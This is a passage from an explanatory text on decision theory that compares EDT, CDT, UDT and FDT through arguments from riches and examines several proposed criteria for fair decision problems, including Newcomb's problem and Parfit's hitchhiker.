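|---|---|---|
| She says Up | 34 | 40 |
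| She says Down | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent compares the two cases in which the forecast is right, 34 and 44, and says Down. The demon can then always tell how the coin landed, so the agent gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. An agent who follows Gallow's rule in effect compares the sums of the two rows, 74 and 66, and says Up. The demon then has to guess, and the agent's average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

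Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply here. When the coin lands tails, both agents have the same information about the game and agree about what they would have done on heads.

Weatherson is criticizing the argument from riches, however, not EDT. If x replaces the payoff of 400, the average under Gallow's rule is (108 + x) / 4, which is below 42 when x is less than 60. The payoff x is available only on heads, where the theories agree. So which theory makes people richer depends on x, even though x is irrelevant to both theories' recommendations where they disagree.

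A UDT agent does take it into account, because she chooses her responses to heads and tails together. She says Up on tails if x is above 60 and Down if x is below 60. Weatherson says the example doesn't count against using arguments from riches to support theories of this general kind, such as the one Levinstein and Soares defend.

### Criteria for a fair problem

Defenders of such theories still need to explain which comparisons are fair. One can always invent a situation that makes any given theory's followers poor. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Lewis's proof doesn't exclude this case, because the host rewards people for the theory they have endorsed and not for what they choose at the table.

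In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) suggests comparing agents only on "decision-determined" problems, where the outcome depends only on the sort of decision the agent makes, given who she is. The outcome may depend on a forecast of that decision, but not on how or when she decides. He contrasts these with "action-determined" problems, in which only the act itself matters. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined.

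One could object that forecasts are an arbitrary side effect of deciding, and that rewarding people for them is like rewarding people for believing the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which a selfish driver spends $20 on food and petrol to rescue a stranded person only if she expects a $100 reward. She has no wish to reward irrationality, and could think of the person as a black box that may or may not produce $100.

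This shows that people can have ordinary reasons to act on forecasts, but not that the people they forecast have equal opportunities. An employer might prefer tall applicants because customers trust them, but tall people's higher incomes still wouldn't be evidence that they make better decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness more narrowly. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The second condition excludes Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon pays people for what they would do in a different problem. A forum commenter proposes a similar condition for thought experiments about UDT. The agent must know from the start which thought experiment she is in, and the predictor may consult only her responses to situations within that experiment, where she still knows this.

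To compare these criteria, take the original problem and a second predictor that leaves the opaque box empty for everyone who follows CDT and fills it for everyone else:

| Criterion | Newcomb's problem | Predictor that penalises CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunities when the agent chooses (Wells) | Unfair | Unfair |
| Outcome depends only on the sort of decision (Yudkowsky) | Fair | Unfair |
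| Accurate beliefs, and only behaviour in this problem matters (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Fair | Unfair |
| Predictor consults only responses within the known problem (forum proposal) | Fair if she knows the rules beforehand | Unfair |

The two predictors are easy to confuse because both leave the opaque box empty for a typical CDT agent. They differ if someone offers her $2,000 to take only that box. She accepts, because this is more than the $1,000 she gives up. Newcomb's predictor foresees her choice and fills the box, so she leaves with $1,002,000. The predictor that penalises CDT still leaves the box empty, so she leaves with $2,000.

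Newcomb's own version may be less fair than the usual one. According to LessWrong's reference page *Newcomb's problem*, he originally specified that the predictor would leave the box empty for anyone who tried to decide by coin flip. Someone who took one box because of a coin flip would then get nothing, while someone who chose it by reasoning would get $1,000,000. The page suggests supposing instead that the predictor can foresee coin flips. One could also treat the agent's probability of one-boxing as her decision, and the original rule would then depend only on her decision.

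Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their definition of fairness includes some problems that seem unfair. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what each player does, but the FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. It would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the matching problem in general. They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but this claim is hard to test without a precise definition of fairness.

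The forum proposal has a different weakness. Its verdict depends on where one problem ends and another begins. If an agent knows only that she is facing Newcomb's Revenge, the demon has consulted her response to some other problem, so it counts as unfair. If she knows from the start that she will face either Revenge or the original, the two together form one problem and the demon has consulted a response within it, so the same demon with the same payoffs counts as fair.
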